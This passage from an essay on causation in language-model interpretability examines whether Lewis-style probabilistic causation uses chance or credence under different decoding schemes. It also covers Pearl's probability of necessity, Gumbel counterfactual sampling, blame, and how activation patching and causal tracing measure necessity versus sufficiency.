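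This setting leaves the case of the fifty components unresolved. The model still writes "is" after any 24 of them are removed. At 25 the two verbs are tied, and at 26 the model switches to "are". Removing any one component doesn't change the verb, so under greedy decoding, by the counterfactual test, none of the fifty is a cause, even though the model would have written "are" if all of them had been removed.

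## Is the probability an objective chance or a credence?

Under greedy decoding, the token "is" can have a softmax value of 0.40 and still be certain to appear. The softmax value and the chance that the token appears are then different quantities, although people call both "the probability of 'is'". The phrase can also mean how often the model writes "is" over a range of prompts, or how strongly an observer expects it. In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief, and an objective chance is a probability that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Whether a component meets the criterion p1 − p0 > t can depend on which of these quantities p1 and p0 stand for.

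### Why Lewis used chances

Lewis's test concerns one effect on one occasion, so it needs the probability of that event, which philosophers call a single-case chance. The chance that a fair coin lands heads on its next toss is 0.5. Someone misled into thinking the coin has two heads has a credence of 1 that it will land heads, but the chance is still 0.5. Lewis connected chance and credence in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) with a rule he called the Principal Principle. Roughly, someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no other information about how it turns out, should have a credence equal to that chance.

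If the criterion uses credences instead, a component can become a cause because somebody learns something. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that no later component uses the output of a certain attention head. On Monday the model writes "is". She thinks that "is" had a probability of 0.60 and would have had the same probability with any other activation in the head, so p1 − p0 is zero and the head is not responsible. On Tuesday she patches the head and finds that the probability falls to 0.25. The difference is now 0.35, so the head has become responsible for Monday's output, although nothing about Monday's run has changed. We would normally say she discovered on Tuesday that the head had been responsible all along. If a colleague had run the patch a week earlier, the head would have been responsible by his credences but not by hers, and neither of them would have been mistaken about its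 responsibility.

Credences also give the wrong probability once someone has seen the output. After the engineer reads "is" on her screen, her credence that it appeared is 1, whatever the head did. To recover 0.60, we would have to ask what her credence would be if she knew the softmax values but not the output. That amounts to using the Principal Principle to infer the chance from her credence.

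A further problem is that evidence can raise someone's credence in an outcome without causing that outcome. If someone who hasn't seen the prompt learns that a singular-noun head is active, they should become more confident that the model will output "is", even if nothing uses the head's output.

People can still have credences about responsibility. The engineer can be 80% confident that the head's p1 − p0 exceeds the threshold, perhaps because she has seen only a limited number of samples. Learning more changes her confidence without changing whether the head is responsible.

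### A program with a fixed seed

Reading the probability as an objective chance also has a difficulty, because ordinary computers are deterministic. To sample a token, the software uses a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence of numbers that look random. Given the weights, the prompt and the seed, only one output is possible.

Suppose "is" and "are" are the only candidates, and the software generates a number u between 0 and 1 and writes "is" whenever u is smaller than the probability of "is". In our example, this probability is 0.60, and patching the head lowers it to 0.25. If u is 0.17, the model writes "is" with or without the patch. If u is 0.43, it writes "is" in the clean run and "are" in the patched run. Once we include u in the description of the run, p1 is 1 and p0 is either 0 or 1. The result is then the same for every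 threshold between 0 and 1, and the criterion becomes the simple counterfactual test.

Lewis thought that chance and determinism were incompatible. He allowed that a deterministic world might contain what he called "counterfeit" chances, which depend on how finely we describe things and so are not quite objective. Jonathan Schaffer defends a similar position in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007). He argues that a probability must meet certain conditions to count as a chance, and that in a deterministic system only probabilities of 0 and 1 can meet them.

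One job of objective chance is to guide belief. Under the Principal Principle, a person's credence should match the chance even if she knows everything about the past, because the chance should already reflect the past. But the seed is part of the past. Someone who knows the seed, weights, prompt and code should be certain that the model will write "is" when u is 0.43. If the chance were 0.60, the principle would require her to be less than certain. Chance is also supposed to imply possibility. If "are" has a 0.40 chance of appearing, it should be possible for the run to end in "are" with the same past and the same laws, but here it is impossible.

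Luke Glynn argues in *Deterministic Chance* (2010) that sciences such as genetics would have probabilistic laws even if physics were deterministic. The probabilities in those laws guide belief and support explanations, just as chances should. He therefore takes them to be real chances, but relative to a level of description. An event can have a chance of 1 relative to the laws of physics and 0.5 relative to the laws of genetics, without contradiction.

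Christian List and Marcus Pivato give this idea a formal basis in *Emergent Chance* (2015). In their argument applied to a language model, the state of the whole program includes the seed and allows only one future. But if we describe the run only by its text and logits, many seeds fit the description and lead to different tokens, so the past at this level leaves the next token open. The chance of "is" at this level is its probability given the full history at this level. Chance still differs from ignorance here. Someone who has read the whole prompt and knows the logits has all the facts that belong to this level, whereas someone who has read only half the prompt is missing some of them, so her probability for "is" is merely a credence.

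The same choice of level appears in work on language models. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), Sander Beckers distinguishes a literal interpretation of a model, which includes the random number generator and its seed, from an idealised one, in which the token is a random variable with the distribution that the network computes. He prefers the idealised interpretation. Suppose the software takes its seed from the time of day, and we ask what the most likely output would have been if the prompt had been different. On the literal interpretation, the answer can change if we add "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday". Beckers points out that computer scientists usually apply the idealised interpretation to programs that use random numbers, to avoid such dependence on irrelevant details.

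A language model suits this level-relative view unusually well. Engineers can replace the number generator with another one, or with a device that draws on physical noise, without changing any logit. If that replacement changed our verdict about an attention head, the verdict would have been partly about the generator. But the seed differs from the microscopic details that philosophers usually have in mind, since it is a single number that a user may have typed in. For someone who fixed the seed to reproduce a run exactly, it is a known fact about that run, and calling 0.60 the chance of "is" would be strange. So 0.60 is best understood as the chance for a model with a given prompt and sampling settings, leaving the seed out. Lewis's test needs a value like this for its threshold to affect the result.

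### What 0.60 can mean

The four candidates for the probability of "is" react differently to the decoding method.

| Reading | If the software samples | If it always takes the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that "is" appears on this run | 0.60 | 1 if "is" has the highest logit, otherwise 0 |
| The model's credence that "is" comes next | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Frequency of "is" over a set of prompts | The average of its softmax values over those prompts | The share of those prompts on which "is" has the highest logit |
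| The investigator's credence | 0.60 if she knows the softmax values but not the seed | 1 or 0 once she knows which token has the highest logit |

The chance equals the softmax value only if the software samples from the softmax distribution unchanged. Most systems let the user set a temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. With two candidates, a temperature of 0.5 moves a probability of 0.60 to 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 to 0.10. The head's effect on the chance of "is" therefore grows from 0.35 to 0.59, although the network itself is unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the two chances approach 1 and 0. A statement of how much a component raises the chance of a behaviour is incomplete without the sampling settings. Beckers goes further and treats one network with two settings as, in effect, two models.

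We can also read 0.60 as the model's own credence about the text. Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text. For each token, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is lowest when every token's probability equals its frequency in that context, so the softmax value resembles a careful forecaster's credence. Beckers similarly suggests that a question such as "Is the King of France bald?" should produce a distribution that reflects little confidence in any answer. The comparison weakens after developers train the model further on ratings of its replies, because there is then no separate text to forecast and the probability mainly governs what the model will write.

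The objection to credences doesn't apply to this reading, because the number stays the same when the investigator learns something. But this reading changes what we are explaining. "The head raised the model's confidence in 'is' from 0.25 to 0.60" describes an effect on a quantity inside the computation, not on the text. This effect involves no chance, because the softmax value is 0.25 every time we run that prompt with that patch. The simple counterfactual test is enough to establish the effect, and the threshold only sets how large a change in confidence we care about. Many patching results are easiest to defend in this form, including those for models that decode greedily.

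A frequency depends on which set of prompts we count, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. "The manager" is a two-word prompt, a prompt with a singular subject, and a prompt about someone's job. The model may write "is" after 50% of the first kind, 40% of the second and 30% of the third, and nothing about this run determines which figure is its probability. Narrowing the class until it contains only this prompt removes the ambiguity. We then count how often "is" appears over repeated runs with different seeds, and the frequency will be close to 0.60 if the software samples and exactly 1 if it always picks the most probable word.

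Frequencies can also be misleading about a single run. Suppose a greedy model writes "is" after 40 of 100 singular subjects, but after only 25 of them when a researcher patches a certain head. The head raises the frequency of "is" by 15 percentage points across the whole set. But if the model still writes "is" after "The manager" with the head patched, the head made no difference to the word on that prompt.

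A researcher's credence is easy to mistake for the chance because the two are equal in the most common situation, when she has computed the softmax but doesn't know the seed. Her credence that the model will output "is" should then be 0.60, the same as the chance. The two differ as soon as she learns the seed or sees the output.

### Would this output have appeared without the component?

When the software samples, p1 and p0 describe what was likely before the draw. Someone investigating an incident usually wants to know something else. The model has already produced the harmful reply, and she wants to know whether that reply would have appeared without the component. Judea Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) puts a number on this. In our notation,

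PN = P(B would not have occurred with C = c′ | C = c and B occurred).

Jin Tian and Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) how far experiments can determine this number. Imagine running the clean and the patched network side by side with the same draw. Let q be the probability that B occurs in both. B occurs in the clean run with probability p1, so it occurs only there with probability p1 − q, and

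PN = (p1 − q) / p1.

Experiments tell us p1 and p0 but not q, since they don't show how the outputs of the two networks go together. All we know is that q can't be larger than p1 or p0, and that it can't be smaller than p1 + p0 − 1, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Substituting these limits gives the bounds:

max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1).

For the common behaviour, with p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.6, q lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and PN between 0.33 and 0.44, so the behaviour would probably have occurred anyway. For the rare behaviour, with p1 = 0.02 and p0 = 0.001, PN is at least 0.95.

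When p1 exceeds p0, the lower bound is 1 − p0/p1, so it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If a component at least doubles the probability of a behaviour, PN is at least one half, and the component is at least as likely as not to have been necessary for each occurrence. A tenfold rise, as in Lewis's examples, guarantees a PN of at least 0.9. This supports preferring the ratio to the difference when the output has already appeared.

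For a pseudo-random draw, PN is itself a kind of credence, because it measures our ignorance of a number that the software did use. In the simple sampler with p1 = 0.9, the behaviour occurs in the clean run when that number, u, is below 0.9, and still occurs after the patch when u is below 0.6. If the log contains the seed, we can work out u and tell whether the patch would have prevented the behaviour. If it doesn't, we know only that u was below 0.9, so PN, the probability that u was at least 0.6, is one third.

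With more than two tokens, the answer can also depend on the order of the software's vocabulary, which is irrelevant to what an attention head did. A common sampling method goes through the tokens in a fixed order, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds u. Suppose the clean run gives "is" 0.60, "are" 0.30 and "was" 0.10, and the patch changes these to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If "is" comes first in the order, PN is 0.58. If the order is "are", "is", "was", then "is" occupies the interval from 0.30 to 0.90 in the clean run and from 0.70 to 0.95 in the patched run. These intervals overlap by 0.20, so PN is 1 − 0.20/0.60 = 0.67.

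### The same noise or a fresh draw

We can avoid this dependence by describing sampling differently. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) add a separate random number to each token's logit and choose the token with the highest total. If these numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the method selects tokens with exactly their softmax probabilities. All the randomness is now in the added noise. They keep the same noise and change the logits to find out what a changed model would have written.

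With two options, this gives the lower bound on PN. Patching lowers the behaviour's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, which reduces its logit lead over the rival from 2.20 to 0.41. The patch changes the output only if the noise favours the rival by an amount between 0.41 and 2.20, which has probability 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Since the behaviour occurs in 0.9 of clean runs, PN is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. With more options, PN can be higher, because a patch that lowers a rival's logit by more than the behaviour's can switch the output from that rival to the behaviour on some draws.

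The method also works on existing text, for which nobody recorded the noise. The original token must have had the highest total of logit plus noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues draw a plausible value for that total, draw lower values for all the other tokens, and subtract the logits to recover the noise. They used this to look for side effects of common interventions on two models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. Some interventions edited the weights to make the model place the Louvre in Rome, or koalas in New Zealand. Others shifted activations to make the model more truthful or to change the gender of the people it describes.

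For each intervention, they took 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens, each beginning with the first five words of a random Wikipedia sentence, and generated what the altered model would have written with the same noise. The texts had little to do with the interventions, so ideally they would not have changed. Even the most precise method, the weight edits, changed 10 to 15% of the text, measured by edit distance. They also applied the Louvre edit to 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris. About 55% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome, while 45% still mentioned Paris. Many also changed in ways unrelated to the location.

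The experiment must use the same noise with and without the intervention. If every token in a 25-token text has a probability of 0.9, a new draw reproduces the text only 7% of the time. A comparison with fresh noise would therefore show large differences even if the intervention had almost no effect.

Beckers objects that the shared noise is invented. On his idealised interpretation, the draw has no hidden part that could carry over into another situation, so the actual run is no evidence of what the draw would have given there. We find out what a model might have written in response to another prompt by running it on that prompt. He proves that this rule follows if we treat the model as truly random, since changing the prompt changes the input to every later draw. He considers only changes of prompt and leaves changes to the model itself for future work. If we extend his rule to a component,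 the probability that the behaviour would not have occurred is 1 − p0, or 0.40 in our example. Lewis's opponents made the same calculation when they went from a 3% chance to a 97% probability.

The table compares the two rules for a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, and gives the highest value of PN that p1 and p0 allow.

| Case | p1 and p0 | Same noise | Fresh draw | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
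| Common behaviour | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| The head and "is" | 0.60 and 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Rare behaviour | 0.02 and 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 1 |
| One of the fifty small components | 0.924 and 0.917 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice by a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the output can switch to a different token only if the intervention multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. This seems reasonable, since an intervention that favours the original token should not replace it. They also show that if there are more than two options and each option's total is its logit plus independent noise from one common distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax. But they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same probabilities with different counterfactuals.

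Beckers argues that many mechanisms satisfy counterfactual stability but give different results, so the property doesn't single out the Gumbel method. He borrows an example with three possible outputs. The one that actually occurred is impossible in the alternative situation, where the other two have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The Gumbel method changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, and he argues that the observation doesn't justify the shift. He also thinks that preferring outputs close to the original makes explanations harder to find, because explanations come from small changes that would have led to a very different output.

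If we do want stability, Beckers suggests imposing it directly, by excluding the tokens it rules out and sampling from the rest. In our two-option example, stability excludes nothing when the behaviour occurred, so the probability that it would not have occurred under the patch is still 0.40. When the behaviour did not occur, stability rules it out after the patch. Averaged over both cases, the behaviour would then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the patched network, but the patched network actually produces it 60% of the time. The Gumbel method avoids this mismatch because its counterfactual outputs average out to p0.

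Fresh draws cause a more serious problem for components that have little effect. For one of the fifty small components, a fresh draw gives an 8% probability that "is" would not have appeared, but almost all of that comes from drawing again, not from the component. If the component had no effect, Beckers's own definitions would keep the original token, because everything the draw depends on would be the same. So the probability would jump from zero to about 8% as soon as the component had the slightest influence, whereas under shared noise it rises gradually from zero.

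Someone who believes that the draw is truly random can consistently reply that this jump is harmless, because 8% is only the chance that "is" would not have appeared and was never meant to measure the component's contribution. But then the fresh-draw figure shouldn't serve as a measure of responsibility. We would have to compare it with the original 7.6% chance of "is" not appearing, which is again a comparison of p1 with p0. The same-noise figure does isolate the component's contribution, but it relies on an assumption about the sampler that experiments on the outputs can't confirm. When the choice matters, it is safest to report the pair of bounds.

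### Can anyone check the answer?

Some researchers doubt that claims about single runs can be tested. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) start from Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts questions by the evidence they need. The lowest rung covers correlations, such as whether certain activations tend to accompany refusals. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on average over a set of prompts. The top rung covers counterfactuals about one case, such as whether, with different activations, the model would have refused a particular prompt that it complied with. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the next rung up, and that claims on the top rung are "largely unverifiable" without controlled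 supervision.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had shown. For instance, researchers might patch activations, find an average effect, and call the result "the circuit" for a behaviour. They caution that some of this is a matter of convention, because words like "encodes" have no agreed causal meaning in the field.

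Their warning applies fully to sampled text whose seed is lost. We can get p0 from the patched network, but no further experiment on it will show what this draw would have produced. The warning is too strong for the logits, which involve no randomness, so a patched rerun shows what they would have been on that occasion. Under greedy decoding, the rerun also shows which token would have appeared. The same is true of sampled text if the seed was recorded, as long as we hold the sampler's actual mechanism fixed, including the order of its vocabulary.

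Even then, we have to specify what stays fixed, as Joshi and colleagues emphasise, and the seed doesn't help us choose. One open problem they list is determining when activation patching gives the same answer as a proper counterfactual about a transformer.

### Blame and the beliefs of agents

Credences do have a place in judgements of responsibility, but they belong to people or systems that choose what to do. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define such a notion in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They first assign an action a degree of responsibility for an outcome, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the facts. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that she should have expected, given her beliefs before acting:

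blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in situation s) × (agent's credence in s), summed over the situations she considers possible.

They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each thought there was a one in ten chance that the live bullets were his, so all ten have a degree of blame of 0.1. If one marksman had secretly checked his rifle and found blanks, his blame would drop to zero, but the cause of death would be the same. This sensitivity to knowledge made credences unsuitable for Lewis's test, but it is appropriate for blame, since what people knew is relevant to how we judge them.

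Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, likewise separates the facts from the agent's beliefs. On his definition, an agent who had control over her action is morally responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold. The first, which depends on the facts, is that her action caused the outcome. The second is that she believed some alternative action would either have made the outcome less likely, or have left it equally likely but made her less likely to cause it.

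The second way covers cases in which an agent expects the outcome regardless. If each member of a squad is certain that the others will shoot, none of them believes that holding fire would make the death less likely. Without this second way, none of them would be responsible. But Beckers gives priority to the probability of the outcome. In his example, an assassin thinks there is a 60% probability that a colleague will turn on a switch and set off a bomb. The assassin turns on a second switch, which guarantees an explosion, but the detonators are wired so that this lowers the probability that he will be the cause from 60% to 40%. He is still responsible, since he knowingly raised the probability of the explosion from 60% to 100%.

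An attention head has no beliefs and makes no choices, so neither definition applies to it. Beckers intends his for whole AI systems that select actions, and it also fits the people who build them. Suppose a developer leaves a component in a model because her tests suggest that it halves the rate of dangerous replies, from 0.02 to 0.01. In fact, it raises the rate from 0.001 to 0.02. When a dangerous reply appears, the component is very probably a cause of it, with a PN of at least 0.95. The developer isn't morally responsible on Beckers's definition, because she believed that removing the component would make such replies more likely. If she then reads an audit with the correct figures and still leaves the component in, she is responsible for later replies that it causes, even though the component itself hasn't changed.

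## What do activation patching and causal tracing measure?

An attention head's p1 − p0 depends on the design of the experiment, though not on anyone's beliefs. Researchers choose which run to change, what value to give the component, and what scale to use when comparing the results. The main methods differ in all three choices, so two teams that both report an "indirect effect" may have measured different things.

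### The first mediation experiments

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought an established statistical method to language models. The paper uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin that also affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect on the disease is therefore direct, and part passes through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

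The behaviour they studied was the choice of pronoun. In their worked example, a model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The ratio of the two, 0.14, is their measure of gender bias. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find how much of this passes through one component, they left "nurse" in the prompt, gave the component the activation it has for "man", and calculated

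indirect effect = (ratio with the component patched) / (ratio on the original prompt) − 1.

This is noising, with a comparison value taken from the sentence about the man. The measure uses the ratio of two tokens' probabilities instead of a single probability. The logit difference is the logarithm of this ratio, so a patch that adds 2 to it multiplies the ratio by e² and always has an indirect effect of e² − 1, or about 6.4.

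Averages on this scale can mislead because a few prompts with large effects can dominate them. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference on each of two prompts, while another adds 4 on one prompt and nothing on the other. Both add 2 on average, but the average indirect effect is 6.4 for the first head and 26.8 for the second. Vig and colleagues tried several other measures, including the difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, and reported that their results held.

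For attention heads they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as the stereotypical ending and "was screaming" as the alternative. They scored each multi-token ending by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is not the probability of the whole ending. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. The sum of the single-head effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%, so testing heads one at a time gave a reasonable estimate of their joint effect, which it would not have done for the fifty small components in the earlier example.

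### Causal tracing in three runs

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses mediation to look for where a model recalls facts. Its method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers store its hidden states. A hidden state is the residual stream at one layer and one position.
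2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state with its clean value, and let the later layers compute from there.

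If P is the probability of the right answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(corrupted, with that state restored) − P(corrupted).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows, with ten noise samples for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. In the middle layers, restoring clean activations had the strongest effect at the last token of the subject.

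| What the researchers restored | Average effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everything (the total effect) | 18.6 |
| One hidden state, at layer 15 | 8.7 |
| The feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive layers | 6.6 |
| The attention outputs of ten consecutive layers | 1.6 |

Restoring a state just before the prediction also had a strong effect, which Meng and colleagues had expected because the logits come from the last position. The effect at the earlier site was a new finding. Based on this and the gap between 6.6 and 1.6, they proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

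These figures describe components of very different sizes. A hidden state contains everything the earlier layers have added to the stream, so layer 15 did not produce the 8.7 points alone. The other two figures are for groups of ten layers, because restoring one layer's feed-forward or attention output generally had a negligible effect. Zhang and Nanda later compared restoring a window of feed-forward layers with restoring the same layers one at a time. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest that restoring a window may stop corrupted information from entering between the layers, or that several layers may perform one computation together. In either case, the effect belongs to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

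The averages also include facts that do not fit the pattern. For a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name. For a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on "Madame".

### A rise from the corrupted run

The criterion p1 − p0 > t compares the run that produced the behaviour with an altered one, whereas causal tracing compares two altered runs. The natural probability of 27.0% is used only in the total effect, while both probabilities in the indirect effect come from runs in which noise corrupts the subject. The indirect effect of 8.7 points therefore measures how much probability a clean state can restore when the subject is corrupted. To find out how much less probable "Seattle" would have been in the clean run if that one state had been different, a researcher would have to put the corrupted state into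 the clean run.

The probability is also an average over noise that the experimenter adds. Suppose restoring a state raises the average probability of "Seattle" from 0.08 to 0.17. Restoring it may have raised the probability to 0.17 under each of ten noise samples, or to 0.98 under one and not at all under the other nine. We can regard the average as the objective chance that "Seattle" appears if the software first draws the noise and then samples the token. But this is a chance for the whole experiment, including a noise generator that had no part in the original output. Changing the noise distribution changes this chance, even with the same model and prompt.

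The noise has to be large enough to disrupt the model's answer. When Meng and colleagues cut it to one standard deviation, the total effect became so small that they could hardly tell the states apart. Heimersheim and Nanda add that with noise only slightly below the original level, the model can still recover the right answer. Some researchers deal with this by selecting their cases. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) kept only facts for which the noise lowered the answer's score by at least a set threshold. It found the same main pattern after halving that threshold and relaxing a second filter.

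Meng and colleagues chose facts for which the model gives the right answer under greedy decoding, so its chance of answering correctly was 1 on every prompt. The probability it assigned to the right answer averaged 27.0%, and their results are best read as claims about that probability.

### Necessary or sufficient

Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same component, because they leave the other components in different states. Suppose two heads, A and B, feed a third component, which produces the behaviour. The arrangement is an AND gate if the third component needs both heads, and an OR gate if either head is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda work through what happens when a researcher patches A.

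| Experiment | AND: both heads needed | OR: either head enough |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A, with B still clean | Behaviour lost | No change |
| Denoising A, with B still corrupted | Nothing restored | Behaviour restored |

In the AND gate, A is necessary but not sufficient. In the OR gate, a clean A is sufficient but not necessary, because B still produces the output when A is corrupted. The same holds for B in both gates. A researcher who patches single components in only one direction will therefore miss both heads in one of the two gates. Noising corresponds to Lewis's counterfactual test, and the OR gate is a case of overdetermination, which has been a problem for that test since it was proposed.

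Denoising can also miss components that are necessary for a behaviour, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron can restore the behaviour by itself because its clean activation already includes the effects of the head and both embeddings.

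A successful restoration may thus identify a place that the information passes through rather than the place where the network computed it. The same could be true of the hidden state at layer 15. Meng and colleagues addressed this by restoring a state while holding the later feed-forward outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change. So the clean states in the low layers had their effect through the feed-forward layers above them. This result is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the averages in the table.

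Components that simply add to a logit form neither kind of gate. Noising and denoising such a component change the logit difference by the same amount, but they can still change the probability by very different amounts, as they did for the head in our first example. A researcher who finds such a gap in probability should check whether it also appears in the logits before concluding that two components interact.

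*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that standard search methods often find only part of an OR gate, so the circuits they return can differ from run to run and leave out key mechanisms. It combines noising with denoising to distinguish AND gates, OR gates and what it calls ADDER gates.

Experiments on real models have found the kind of asymmetry that an OR gate would produce. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) patched sparse features associated with hypernymy (the relation of "animal" to "dog") and hyponymy (the relation of "dog" to "animal"). Features for hypernymy were highly sufficient but not very necessary, while a compact set of features for hyponymy was both sufficient and necessary. The paper attributes this difference to the models encoding hypernymy redundantly, across many features. The tests measured the output of a probe, a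 separate classifier that reads the model's activations, so they show how the models represent these relations but not how the relations affect the text.

The names of these quantities are also confusing. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" starts from a baseline condition and inserts the mediator's value from the other condition. Vig and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both use this form, but with different baselines. Vig and colleagues start from the ordinary prompt and so measure necessity, while Meng and colleagues start from the corrupted prompt and so measure sufficiency. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use "natural indirect effect" for noising and "pure indirect effect" for denoising, and acknowledge in a footnote that Pearl called the second one natural.

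Recent work also varies the inserted activation and the kind of model. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looks for attention heads that help a model infer a task from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. It scrambles the examples, pairing "House" with "Cold", for instance, and then inserts a head's average activation from intact prompts. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies patching to reward models, which score replies instead of writing them.

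| Work | Run that researchers alter | Value they insert | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Ordinary prompt | Activation from a prompt with a different gender | Ratio of two probabilities |
| Meng and colleagues | Prompt with noise on the subject | Activation from the same prompt without noise | Probability of the right answer |
| *Causality ≠ Invariance* | Prompt with scrambled examples | Average activation over intact prompts | Probability of the right answer |
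| *reward-lens*, by default | The reply that people preferred | Activation from the reply they rejected | Reward score |

In the third row, the inserted value is an average that the head may never have had on any run, so the result concerns the head's general role rather than what it did on one occasion. The last row uses a reward score instead of a probability. The counterfactual test still applies, but we can't ask whether the score is a chance or a credence.

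### What the corruption changes

The choice of contrasting prompt determines what activation patching measures. Heimersheim and Nanda give several contrasts for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence helps locate where the model represents the language.

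*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that using zero or a dataset average as the comparison value takes the network too far from activations that could really occur. Adding random noise to the embeddings raises the same worry.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of corruption matters by running the same searches with two methods. They either added noise to the key tokens, as in causal tracing, or replaced them with similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". Both versions used denoising. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five adjacent feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly stood out with replaced tokens. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They do not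 conclude that noise inflates the results, because replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

Zhang and Nanda's other main test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already described a circuit of attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, so Zhang and Nanda could compare their results with it. The circuit includes name movers, which copy a name to the output; S-inhibition heads, which influence what name the name movers attend to; and negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect of all heads.

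| Output measure | Corruption | S-inhibition heads found, of 4 | Negative name movers found, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Replaced token | 3 | 1 |
| Probability | Noise | 2 | 2 |
| Logit difference | Replaced token | 3 | 2 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 3 | 2 |
| KL divergence | Replaced token | 3 | 2 |
| KL divergence | Noise | 2 | 2 |

Replacing tokens and adding noise identified different sets of heads on every measure once the other classes in the circuit were included. All the heads identified belonged to the known circuit, but important ones were missing. With probability as the measure, replacing tokens identified one of the three name movers and adding noise identified none. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John" identified all three in almost every version of the method. A name mover can therefore pass or fail the same test depending on which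 words of the prompt the researcher changes.

Zhang and Nanda also looked for signs that noise breaks the model instead of just removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the corruption swapped one name for another, they did the same with the names reversed. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the entire logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. If noise does break the model, a p0 obtained with noise partly describes a malfunctioning network, rather than the probability of the behaviour in a working network with a different value in one place.

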